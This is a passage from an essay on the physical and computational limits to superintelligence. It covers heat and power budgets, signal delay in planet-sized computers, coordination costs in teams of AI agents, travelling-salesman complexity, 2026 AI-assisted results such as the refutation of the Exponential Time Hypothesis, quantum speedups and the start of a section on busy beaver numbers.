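An engineer can lower this bound by reducing F, which cannot go below 1. Once F reaches 1, only better algorithms can lower the bound further, by raising a, the score per irreversible operation. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) extends the framework to systems that learn on one kind of hardware and then work on another.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that I is at most aN. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning loses information when it merges possible futures and overwrites memories. But Bennett's method can carry out the same plan with almost no erasure and get the same score. Perrier acknowledges that it's unclear how widely the assumption holds. Nobody has measured the value of a, so the formula doesn't yet give a maximum score for any amount of power.

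*Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2019) also suggests that heat is a poor measure of intelligence. For the universal computers studied, the least heat needed to produce a given output stays below a fixed constant, however complex the output is. This is possible because a program can contain the text it prints. The program can then be recovered from the output, so the computer loses almost no information. Finding a good text to put in the program may still take an enormous amount of work. The average heat over all inputs is infinite in this model, so low heat depends on having the right input.

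### Heat, power and money

Large computers have trouble getting rid of heat long before they reach any quantum limit. A cube twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area through which heat can leave. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) concludes that in a sufficiently large conventional computer, only as much material as would fit in an outer shell could be active. Reversible machines could use more of their volume because they produce less heat per operation.

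Power supply is a nearer limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of data centres across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 operations. Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's energy use in 2021 could power about 10^35 operations on the best conventional chips, roughly 10 billion times the number used to train GPT-4. The price of electricity has mattered less than the price of chips. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years would have cost about $3,000.

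Waste heat from computing on a much larger scale would warm the planet. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that more computing inevitably means more waste heat, which is true for conventional chips once their efficiency stops improving. Suppose nuclear-powered computers gave off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly equal to the present warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. At the B200's efficiency, those computers could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations per second, enough for nearly three trillion brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. Heat therefore seriously limits the growth of computing, but it would not keep total computing power anywhere near the human level.

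### Operations and ability

We cannot tell from these figures how capable a machine could be, because nobody knows how ability grows with computation. Genewein and colleagues think each equal step in ability may require many times more computation than the last, or ability may grow in proportion to computation.

Chess shows how little the hardware limit may matter. Engines gain roughly 220 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Lloyd's computer is 35 tenfold increases above a B200 chip, which would add 7,700 points and take an engine past even the highest estimates of the rating for perfect play. The trend must therefore stop before hardware reaches Lloyd's limit, because the game itself limits how well it can be played.

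For other problems, even Lloyd's computer would achieve little without good methods. Suppose a machine looks for a useful program by trying every possible one, starting with the shortest, and needs only one operation to test each. Every additional bit doubles the number of candidates. In a year, a B200 chip could test every program up to about 76 bits long, and Lloyd's computer could reach about 192 bits, the length of 24 characters of text. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) makes a similar calculation for the whole universe, which by one of Lloyd's estimates has performed at most 10^120 operations. With that many operations, blind search could not be sure of finding a program longer than about 400 bits. Programmers routinely write programs millions of bits long because they build on earlier work, and Özkural concludes that incremental learning is remarkably important.

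Better software might therefore add more than better chips. Forethought estimates that software improvements could be worth a trillionfold increase in computing, compared with a few millionfold from chips that approach Landauer's limit. The software figure is very rough, because it starts from a guess that a future model will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses while growing up. Forethought then multiplies this by 10,000 to 10 billion, to allow for better training data than people get and better learning methods than the brain's, and takes the midpoint of the resulting range. No law of physics sets the allowance for better data and methods, and nobody has yet built a system that learns as efficiently as a person in every domain.

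## A planet-sized mind: the limits set by signal delay and coordination

Engineers who can get no more computation from each kilogram of a machine can still add mass. This raises the machine's total computing power, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. Because nothing travels faster than light, a very large mind cannot also be tightly integrated at high speed.

### Sandberg's giant computer

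The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg worked out what physics allows for "Jupiter brains", giant computers that need not be as large as Jupiter, in *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999). *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) describes his design for one called Zeus. Zeus is a sphere 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, built mostly of diamond-like carbon. Fusion reactors power it, and radiators on a surrounding shield release its heat into space.

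Optical links take up more than 99.9% of Zeus's volume, even though only 1% of them cover long distances. The processors and memory fill a layer only 1.35 kilometres thick.

Zeus is also close to the largest size its material could support. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of university course notes on Sandberg's paper, gives a limit of about 10,000 kilometres for a diamond-like solid, beyond which the pressure at the centre would break its chemical bonds. Sandberg has since said that a planet-sized computer would implode under its own weight. StatNano (2024), which quotes him, suggests spreading the mass across a swarm of separate nodes. That would relieve the pressure but lengthen the delays, since light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit.

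### Size against speed

Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 42 milliseconds. A one-gigahertz processor completes about 42 million cycles in that time, and light travels only 30 centimetres in each cycle. Brain signals travel at up to roughly 100 metres per second, about three million times slower than light, but they cross the head in one or two milliseconds. A neuron can hardly fire more than once in that time, so the parts of a brain can stay coordinated.

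Sandberg's measure of this is the ratio

S = size / (time per step × signal speed),

which is the number of steps each part takes while a signal crosses the whole system.

| System | Width | Time per step | Signal speed | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | 100 metres per second | 1 |
| Computer chip | 1 cm | 1 nanosecond | A tenth of light speed | 0.3 |
| Earth-sized computer | 12,700 km | 1 nanosecond | Light speed | 42 million |
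| Zeus, with one-gigahertz processors | 18,000 km | 1 nanosecond | Light speed | 60 million |

When S is around 1 or less, each part can receive the others' results before it does much more computation. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a planet-sized system would have to run at about 25 steps per second to stay synchronised. Careful placement of the parts would not help much, because the average distance between two random points in a sphere is slightly more than the sphere's radius.

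The same ratio shows how large a fast mind could be. A mind that worked at the speed of a human brain could be 300 kilometres wide and as well integrated as a brain, because light crosses that distance in a millisecond. At 10,000 times human speed, the rate in Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence, it could be only 30 metres wide, and at a million times human speed only 30 centimetres. Signal delay therefore limits speed superintelligence most directly. But it still leaves plenty of room, since a sphere 30 metres across has about ten million times the volume of a human brain, although cooling it would be difficult.

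When cooling is the limit, a larger, slower machine can do more computing in total. According to the same blog post, a sphere of quantum-dot processors cooled only by radiation from its surface could have a radius of 470 metres before it reached 3,600 kelvin, the temperature at which molecular matter melts. Running the processors at about 3% of full speed would cut the heat from each cubic metre a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger sphere would do about 30 million times as much computing. But the regions that could stay synchronised would be only about 32 times as wide, so the sphere would contain roughly 30,000 times as many of them and would be more like a society than a single mind.

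### Deciding on old information

Sandberg expects such a machine to be a hierarchy, in which small groups of processors work in step and exchange messages with other groups more slowly. For a part that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, a signal from the other side of the Earth would seem to take seven minutes, and one from the far side of the swarm nearly four months. Such a part would often have to act before it could consult the rest.

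Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers an agent that works around signal delay by stationing copies of itself wherever it might need to respond quickly and letting them act on shared predictions. The difficulty is keeping the copies in agreement, and Takahashi cites two theorems about this.

The first is Brewer's CAP theorem. Suppose two copies manage the same bank account and the connection between them fails. If both keep approving withdrawals, they may overdraw the account. To prevent this, at least one has to stop approving withdrawals until the connection is restored.

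Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved the second theorem in 1985 for networks in which a message may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If even one member of the network may fail, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement in a finite time, because they cannot tell a failed member from a slow one.

Takahashi acknowledges that real systems can often avoid both problems by waiting for the fault to clear. The theorems therefore limit how quickly a group can be sure of agreeing, but seldom prevent agreement altogether. He concludes that only a limited amount of computing power can contribute to a decision with a deadline, however many copies an agent makes. If a machine must consult its other parts and respond within a millisecond, those parts must lie within 150 kilometres. This limit could matter a great deal in missile defence or high-speed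 trading, but hardly at all in drug design.

### Amdahl's law

Even with instant signals, a group cannot finish a job until it has completed all the steps that must be done in order. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits parallel computers. If s is the fraction of the work that must be done in sequence and n is the number of processors, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

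Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 5% of it is serial. Twenty processors can share the other 95 hours, so the job takes 5 + 4.75 = 9.75 hours, about ten times faster. With 1,000 processors it takes 5.1 hours. No number of processors can bring it below 5 hours, so the maximum speedup is twentyfold.

*Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026) applies the law to teams of AI programs that write software. One such system, Gas Town, runs 20 to 30 agents at once in seven specialised roles. If 5% of a project had to be done one step at a time, 30 agents could finish the project at most about 12 times as fast as one.

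Amdahl's law limits collective superintelligence, but speed and quality superintelligence can loosen the limit. A processor ten times as fast would do five hours of serial work in half an hour, and a better thinker might find a method with fewer serial steps.

In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. He and his colleagues enlarged three scientific calculations to suit a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial part of each calculation hardly grew with the rest, so they reported speedups of more than 1,000. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a group can finish a fixed job much more than how much work the group can do.

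### Communication, shared errors and specialisation

The members of a group also have to spend time coordinating with each other. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten members and 499,500 for a thousand. Fred Brooks used this formula in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to help explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. A hierarchy needs only n − 1 links, but each manager has to condense what the members below report, and important details may get lost.

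Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of AI systems could manage with fewer layers of management because they can exchange information much faster than people. An AI chief executive might talk directly to every employee. It would still have to take in all the replies and act on them, so faster communication would raise the limit but not remove it.

Adding members helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. Eleven identical copies that all make the same errors are still right only 70% of the time. More generally, if each member's estimate has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n estimates has an error with variance

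v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a million members are no more accurate than five independent ones. A collective superintelligence made of copies could therefore produce an enormous amount of work without becoming much better at answering questions that its underlying model gets wrong.

Specialisation can let a group achieve more than its members could separately. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have discovered general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every scientific book available. They report that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because the "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. It is still unclear how much such similar agents can gain from division of labour. Unlike human organisations, AI developers can train a real specialist once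 and then copy it as often as they need.

### Measured results from groups of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison so far of single agents with teams. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents in the four kinds of team worked independently, reported to a central coordinator, talked to each other as equals, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to each other. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

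The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces. Teams of equals did 9.2% better at searching the web. In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but only 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the work.

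Fixing the computing budget helps isolate the effect of organisation, but it puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets less computing power. In practice, a company that adds agents usually adds computing power too. The 45% threshold is approximate, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at ranking forms of organisation, and picked the best one in 87% of cases not used to build it.

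*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents in groups that all ran on the same language model. Adding agents generally improved performance at first and then reduced it, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of their number. In logical reasoning, eight agents running Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, were about 27% less accurate than one, because redundant and conflicting arguments disrupted the chain of reasoning. Accuracy fell less on factual questions, and larger groups sometimes recovered part of the loss.

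Adding agents can also increase total output while reducing efficiency. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20 in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. Most models completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. The agents struggled to handle all the requests and submit their finished work in time.

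Some groups of agents have been much larger. In *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025), performance rose almost in proportion to the number of agents up to 500, and coordination took less than 10% of computing time. Beyond 500, the agents spent most of the running time reaching agreement, and people occasionally had to break a deadlock. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000.

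These declines show the limits of particular systems, most of them built on models that are now out of date. Better organisation may raise those limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes restricting which agents interact, to reduce coordination while keeping the benefits of parallel work and specialisation. No such scheme can help much with a task like the planning game, because little of the work can be divided among agents.

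### Work that divides easily

Many valuable tasks need hardly any coordination. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. A system can work on one theorem without information about work on the others, and the same is largely true of translating books or screening possible drugs. For such tasks, an Earth-sized computer could be divided into an enormous number of separate minds, each small enough to think quickly. They would receive each other's results late, but this would hardly reduce total output. Signal delay therefore limits how unified a collective superintelligence can be much more than how much it can produce.

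The effect on quality superintelligence is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether better thinking requires a larger integrated mind or only a better design. A better design of the same size would add no delay. But if some ideas could arise only in a single mind as large as the Earth, and that mind had to be as well integrated as a human brain, it would think about 42 times more slowly than a person.

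## The travelling salesman problem: the limits set by computational complexity

When a problem's difficulty grows quickly enough with its size, a larger or faster computer can solve only slightly larger cases. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. No known method guarantees an answer within a human lifetime for 100 cities with arbitrary distances between them. Yet people have found tours of more than 80,000 places and proved that they are the shortest possible.

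A tour can begin anywhere and run in either direction, so n cities have (n − 1)!/2 different tours. That is 12 for five cities, 181,440 for ten and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty. A program that checked 800 million tours per second, one after another, would need about 1,000 years for 22 cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need that long to find the best route. But in 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, described a method that needs only about two billion steps for 22 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds.

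The 1962 method works because the best way to finish a tour depends only on where the salesman is and which cities remain, not on the order of the earlier visits. So for each set of visited cities and each current city, the program keeps only the shortest route. This takes about n^2 × 2^n steps for n cities, and each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (Andoni, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the fastest exact method in the worst case.

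Hardware cannot keep up with such growth. With unlimited memory, one Nvidia B200 chip could handle about 64 cities in a year this way. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which runs as fast as physics allows, could handle about 178.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone shown such a tour can check it quickly by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, so that every problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

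The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The same algorithm could then schedule factories, break most encryption and prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof.

If P is not equal to NP, no algorithm can find the shortest tour for every set of n cities in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. This limit would apply to any reasoner, including a superintelligence, that an ordinary computer could simulate with at most a polynomial slowdown. But it would concern only worst-case complexity, which is how the time needed for the hardest instances grows with the number of cities. It would not determine the time needed for any particular set of cities or prove that the time doubles with each added city.

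Proving that a tour is the shortest is also harder than showing that a short tour exists. Nobody knows how to prove that no shorter tour exists in a form that is always easy to check, and most of the work behind the records goes into this proof.

### How people solve enormous instances

The programs that find good tours use local search. They start with any tour, remove a few links, reconnect the pieces differently and keep the result if it is shorter. They repeat this until no such change shortens the tour, then try again from other tours and combine the best parts of the results.

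In December 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo sent the walking times between 81,998 South Korean bars to Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, who wrote the leading local-search program, LKH. The team's *korea81998 Computation* reports that within an hour he had a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. The next day he merged 47 tours into one that takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, to walk. That tour was the shortest possible, but the team did not prove this until March 2025.

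The proof used linear programming, a method for minimising a total subject to rules about sums. The program gives every link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to 2, for one link in and one out. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the smallest total length under them cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour.

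At first this lower bound is too low. With six cities in two distant groups of three, for instance, the shortest solution is two separate triangles. The program adds a rule that the links between the groups must add up to at least 2. It keeps looking for rules that all tours obey but the current solution breaks. Each new rule, called a cutting plane, can raise the bound. When progress stalls, the program picks a link and considers the tours that use it separately from those that don't. Once the bound reaches the length of the best known tour, that tour must be optimal.

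| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems after splitting | Computing time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The largest instance with a proven optimal solution is slightly bigger. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes this instance, which came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. A program called Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006.

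Near-optimal tours exist for far larger instances, and the same kind of lower bound shows how close they are to the optimum. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes an instance with 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases, for which the best tour in 2007 was within 0.0474% of the optimum. A tour of 1,331,906,450 stars is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible, according to a Waterloo page quoted in geeknews's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. A superintelligence could therefore shorten these two tours only slightly, and could not shorten the tour of the Korean bars at all.

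### Hard instances and typical ones

The number of stops is a poor guide to how hard a tour is to compute. The tour of the Korean bars has far more stops than the British pub crawl, but it took less than a fifth of the computing time. The team had improved its methods, but it could not rule out that it had been lucky with this instance.

Researchers can construct hard instances. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) built instances in which the number of rules needed to prevent separate loops grows at least as fast as 1.618^n. They also built hard instances from points on a flat map, and Concorde's solving time grew exponentially on them. Earlier work cited in *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) proves that local search can also take exponentially long to finish when it exchanges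 five or more links at a time.

Bars and towns cluster along roads instead of lying in such patterns, and the worst case matters mainly when someone deliberately constructs it. Because of the clustering, a good tour rarely needs a link between distant places, and a program can ignore nearly all the possible links.

### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

Several writers have used computational complexity to argue that AI will never get far ahead of people. The technologist Ramez Naam suggested that designing minds may be a hard problem. If its difficulty grew with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they were, which is 70% of its own level. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the AI could produce a mind at its own level by copying itself. He also points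 out that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, and that progress would matter even if it eventually stopped, as long as it stopped well above the human level.

Gwern then breaks the general argument into premises and disputes nearly all of them.

| Premise | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact answers to the worst cases of a general problem, and agents can usually make do with less |
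| The best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than the rest | Better code, special hardware and more computers can make a large difference |
| Slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards | In a competition, a tiny advantage can win everything |
| Slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects | Advantages accumulate, like compound interest |
| If each AI has small effects, all AIs together do too | Copies are cheap, so there could be billions |

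The travelling salesman problem strongly supports the reply about exact answers. People can also change a problem to suit their tools. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly doesn't need better navigation if someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow.

Gwern's reply about larger instances is weaker. A thousandfold increase in speed lets the 1962 method handle only about ten more cities, and a billionfold increase about thirty more. The record for exact solutions nevertheless rose from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900, mostly because mathematicians found ways to exploit the structure of real instances.

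As an example of the rewards, Gwern describes a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its planning. If the company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, cutting costs by 1.5% raises its profit by nearly half. But tours are already within a fraction of a percent of the optimum, so the saving has to come from elsewhere, such as parking, traffic or the location of depots. The University of Waterloo's *Traveling Salesman Problem* mentions an Amazon routing contest with a $100,000 prize. The contest scored entries by how closely they matched the routes of experienced drivers, who know about parking and traffic.

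Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are all-powerful. That seems right as a general conclusion, but computational hardness may still protect specific things.

### Where hardness protects

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every case, so they design them that way. The widely used cipher AES-256 scrambles a message with a random key of 256 bits. There are about 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys, and after more than 25 years of attempts nobody has published a method much faster than trying them all. Even testing one key per operation, Lloyd's computer would take about 7 × 10^18 years to try every key, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe.

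Most of Gwern's ways around complexity limits fail when the problem is guessing an encryption key. An approximate answer is useless, because a key with one wrong bit out of 256 produces gibberish, which can't be used to tell that the key is nearly right. Random keys also have no structure to exploit, as towns along a road do, and being slightly better at guessing them brings no advantage.

Strong encryption protects a message in transit much better than it protects the people at either end, because an attacker can still change the problem instead of breaking the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking the mathematics, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hardware bugs, tapping cables between data centres and putting a backdoor into a standard for generating random numbers. In a discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, one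 participant expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence but doubts that this would protect anyone who keeps the key on a computer that the superintelligence can take apart.

The protection also rests on experience, since nobody has proved that AES is secure. Even a proof that P is not equal to NP would not be enough, because it would guarantee only that some instances are hard. The one-time pad is an exception, because it uses a random key as long as the message and uses it only once. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of thinking can recover the missing information.

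### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 2026 AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions about how hard NP-hard problems are. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

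OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the result to an internal Claude model. Both companies had the proof checked in Lean. The algorithms take time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can work and the hypothesis is false. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have published a self-contained 18-page proof, which they developed with extensive help from ChatGPT. People therefore no longer have to rely on the original proofs.

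OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general type would help below about 2^6000 variables.

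The theoretical effect is also smaller than it first seemed. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an assumption from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. For cities on a flat map, the hypothesis ruled out any exact method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 assumption still rules out an exact method whose exponent grows as n^0.49.

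The fastest known algorithm for the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances still takes about 2^n steps for n cities. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new 3-SAT algorithm to help.

The episode is still a reason to be cautious about conjectured limits. Many experts had trusted this one for 27 years, and it failed within months of AI systems becoming good at research mathematics.

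### Other results of 2026

Some of the new algorithms are nearly as fast as any algorithm can be. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the points in a network. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Any algorithm needs linear time just to read its input, so this one can be improved only by a constant factor. The practical gain is small, because an algorithm from 2000 was already within a tiny factor of linear time for any network that could exist.

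Also in November, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One was to find a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Linear programming has been known to be in P since 1979, but earlier algorithms could need more steps for longer numbers.

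The other solution proves a limit on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs by moving from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. It disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path always joins any two corners. On some problems, the simplex method must therefore take a very long route no matter how it chooses each step. It is usually fast in practice, which is why Concorde can rely on it.

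AI has also strengthened the limits on approximation. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture among the results that OpenAI released in October. The proof affects the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP. Some hard problems therefore remain hard even when an approximate answer would do, although programs do much better than the guarantee on typical networks.

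A capable AI can also find shortcuts in individual instances. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes three problems from a standard library of hard optimisation problems. Nobody had been able to prove that the best known solutions to these three were optimal. The model proved it for all three, in 11 to 34 minutes each.

### Where P versus NP stands

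P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Quanta Magazine reported on two proofs of a related algebraic conjecture in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. Nearly all experts believe that P is not equal to NP, but they disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November, after a run of AI results, that for the first time he felt in his bones that a proof was not far off. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach and repeats an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

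Fortnow's pessimism has some support. He noted in October that none of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts made progress on whether P equals NP. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis took a single new algorithm, whereas proving that P differs from NP means ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has imagined. Theorists have also proved that several broad families of techniques cannot produce such a proof. But predictions about what AI cannot prove have a poor record in 2026.

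A proof that P does not equal NP would hardly change what machines can do, since engineers already assume that no fast general method exists. Proving that P equals NP could change a great deal, but only if the proof came with a practical algorithm. An algorithm that took n^1000 steps for n cities would be too slow to use even for ten cities.

### What quantum computers add

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, lets a quantum computer find one marked item among N in about √N steps. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do better on a list with no structure to exploit. For finding an AES-256 key, this reduces 2^256 trials to about 2^128 steps. The steps must run in sequence, so at a billion per second they would take about 10^22 years.

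Grover's algorithm alone is a poor way to find the shortest tour. For 30 cities, searching all the tours would take about 2 × 10^15 steps, compared with about 10^12 for the 1962 method on an ordinary computer. Quantum algorithms do better when they combine the two methods, storing the best short paths in advance and then searching for the best way to join them. *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) reduced the best known time for n cities from about 1.7274^n to 1.70961^n.

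Ignoring smaller factors, a quantum computer could then handle 78 cities in the same number of steps as an ordinary computer needs for 60. For 60 cities, it would also need a memory with about 10^14 entries that it could read in many places at once.

Some problems allow much larger gains. Shor's algorithm from 1994 factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, because it exploits a hidden repeating pattern. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which suggests that such gains depend on special structure. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), human experts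 have worked through and understood the proof.

The theorem is about how many times an algorithm has to read its input. Suppose a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits after T reads. An ordinary computer can then give nearly the same answer for most strings in a number of reads that is at most a fixed power of T. Shor's algorithm is consistent with this, because a random string almost never has the repeating pattern that the algorithm needs.

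The theorem still allows a large reduction in reads, since T^4, for example, is a trillion when T is a thousand. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described a search problem on random inputs for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than a classical one.

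## The busy beaver numbers: questions no reasoner can settle

A computer with unlimited time and memory could solve any travelling salesman problem by trying every tour. But there are other kinds of questions that even that computer could not always answer, because no single method answers all of them correctly. The simplest are about how long a small program can run before it stops.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

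In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that became the standard definition of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. It also has a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A rule can also tell the machine to halt. Here are the rules of a machine with two states, A and B:

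| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

Starting in state A on a tape full of 0s, this machine halts after six steps. Some two-state machines never halt, but none that halts takes more than six steps, so the second busy beaver number, BB(2), is 6. In general, BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes from a tape full of 0s.

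With enough states, a Turing machine can run any program that a laptop can. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that no machine, however intelligent, could compute anything a Turing machine cannot. As far as anyone knows, every physical process obeys quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly. This is a well-supported belief about physics, not a theorem.

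The halting problem asks for one algorithm that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Simply running the program isn't enough, because one that has run for a year might stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists:

1. Suppose an algorithm H always gives the right answer.
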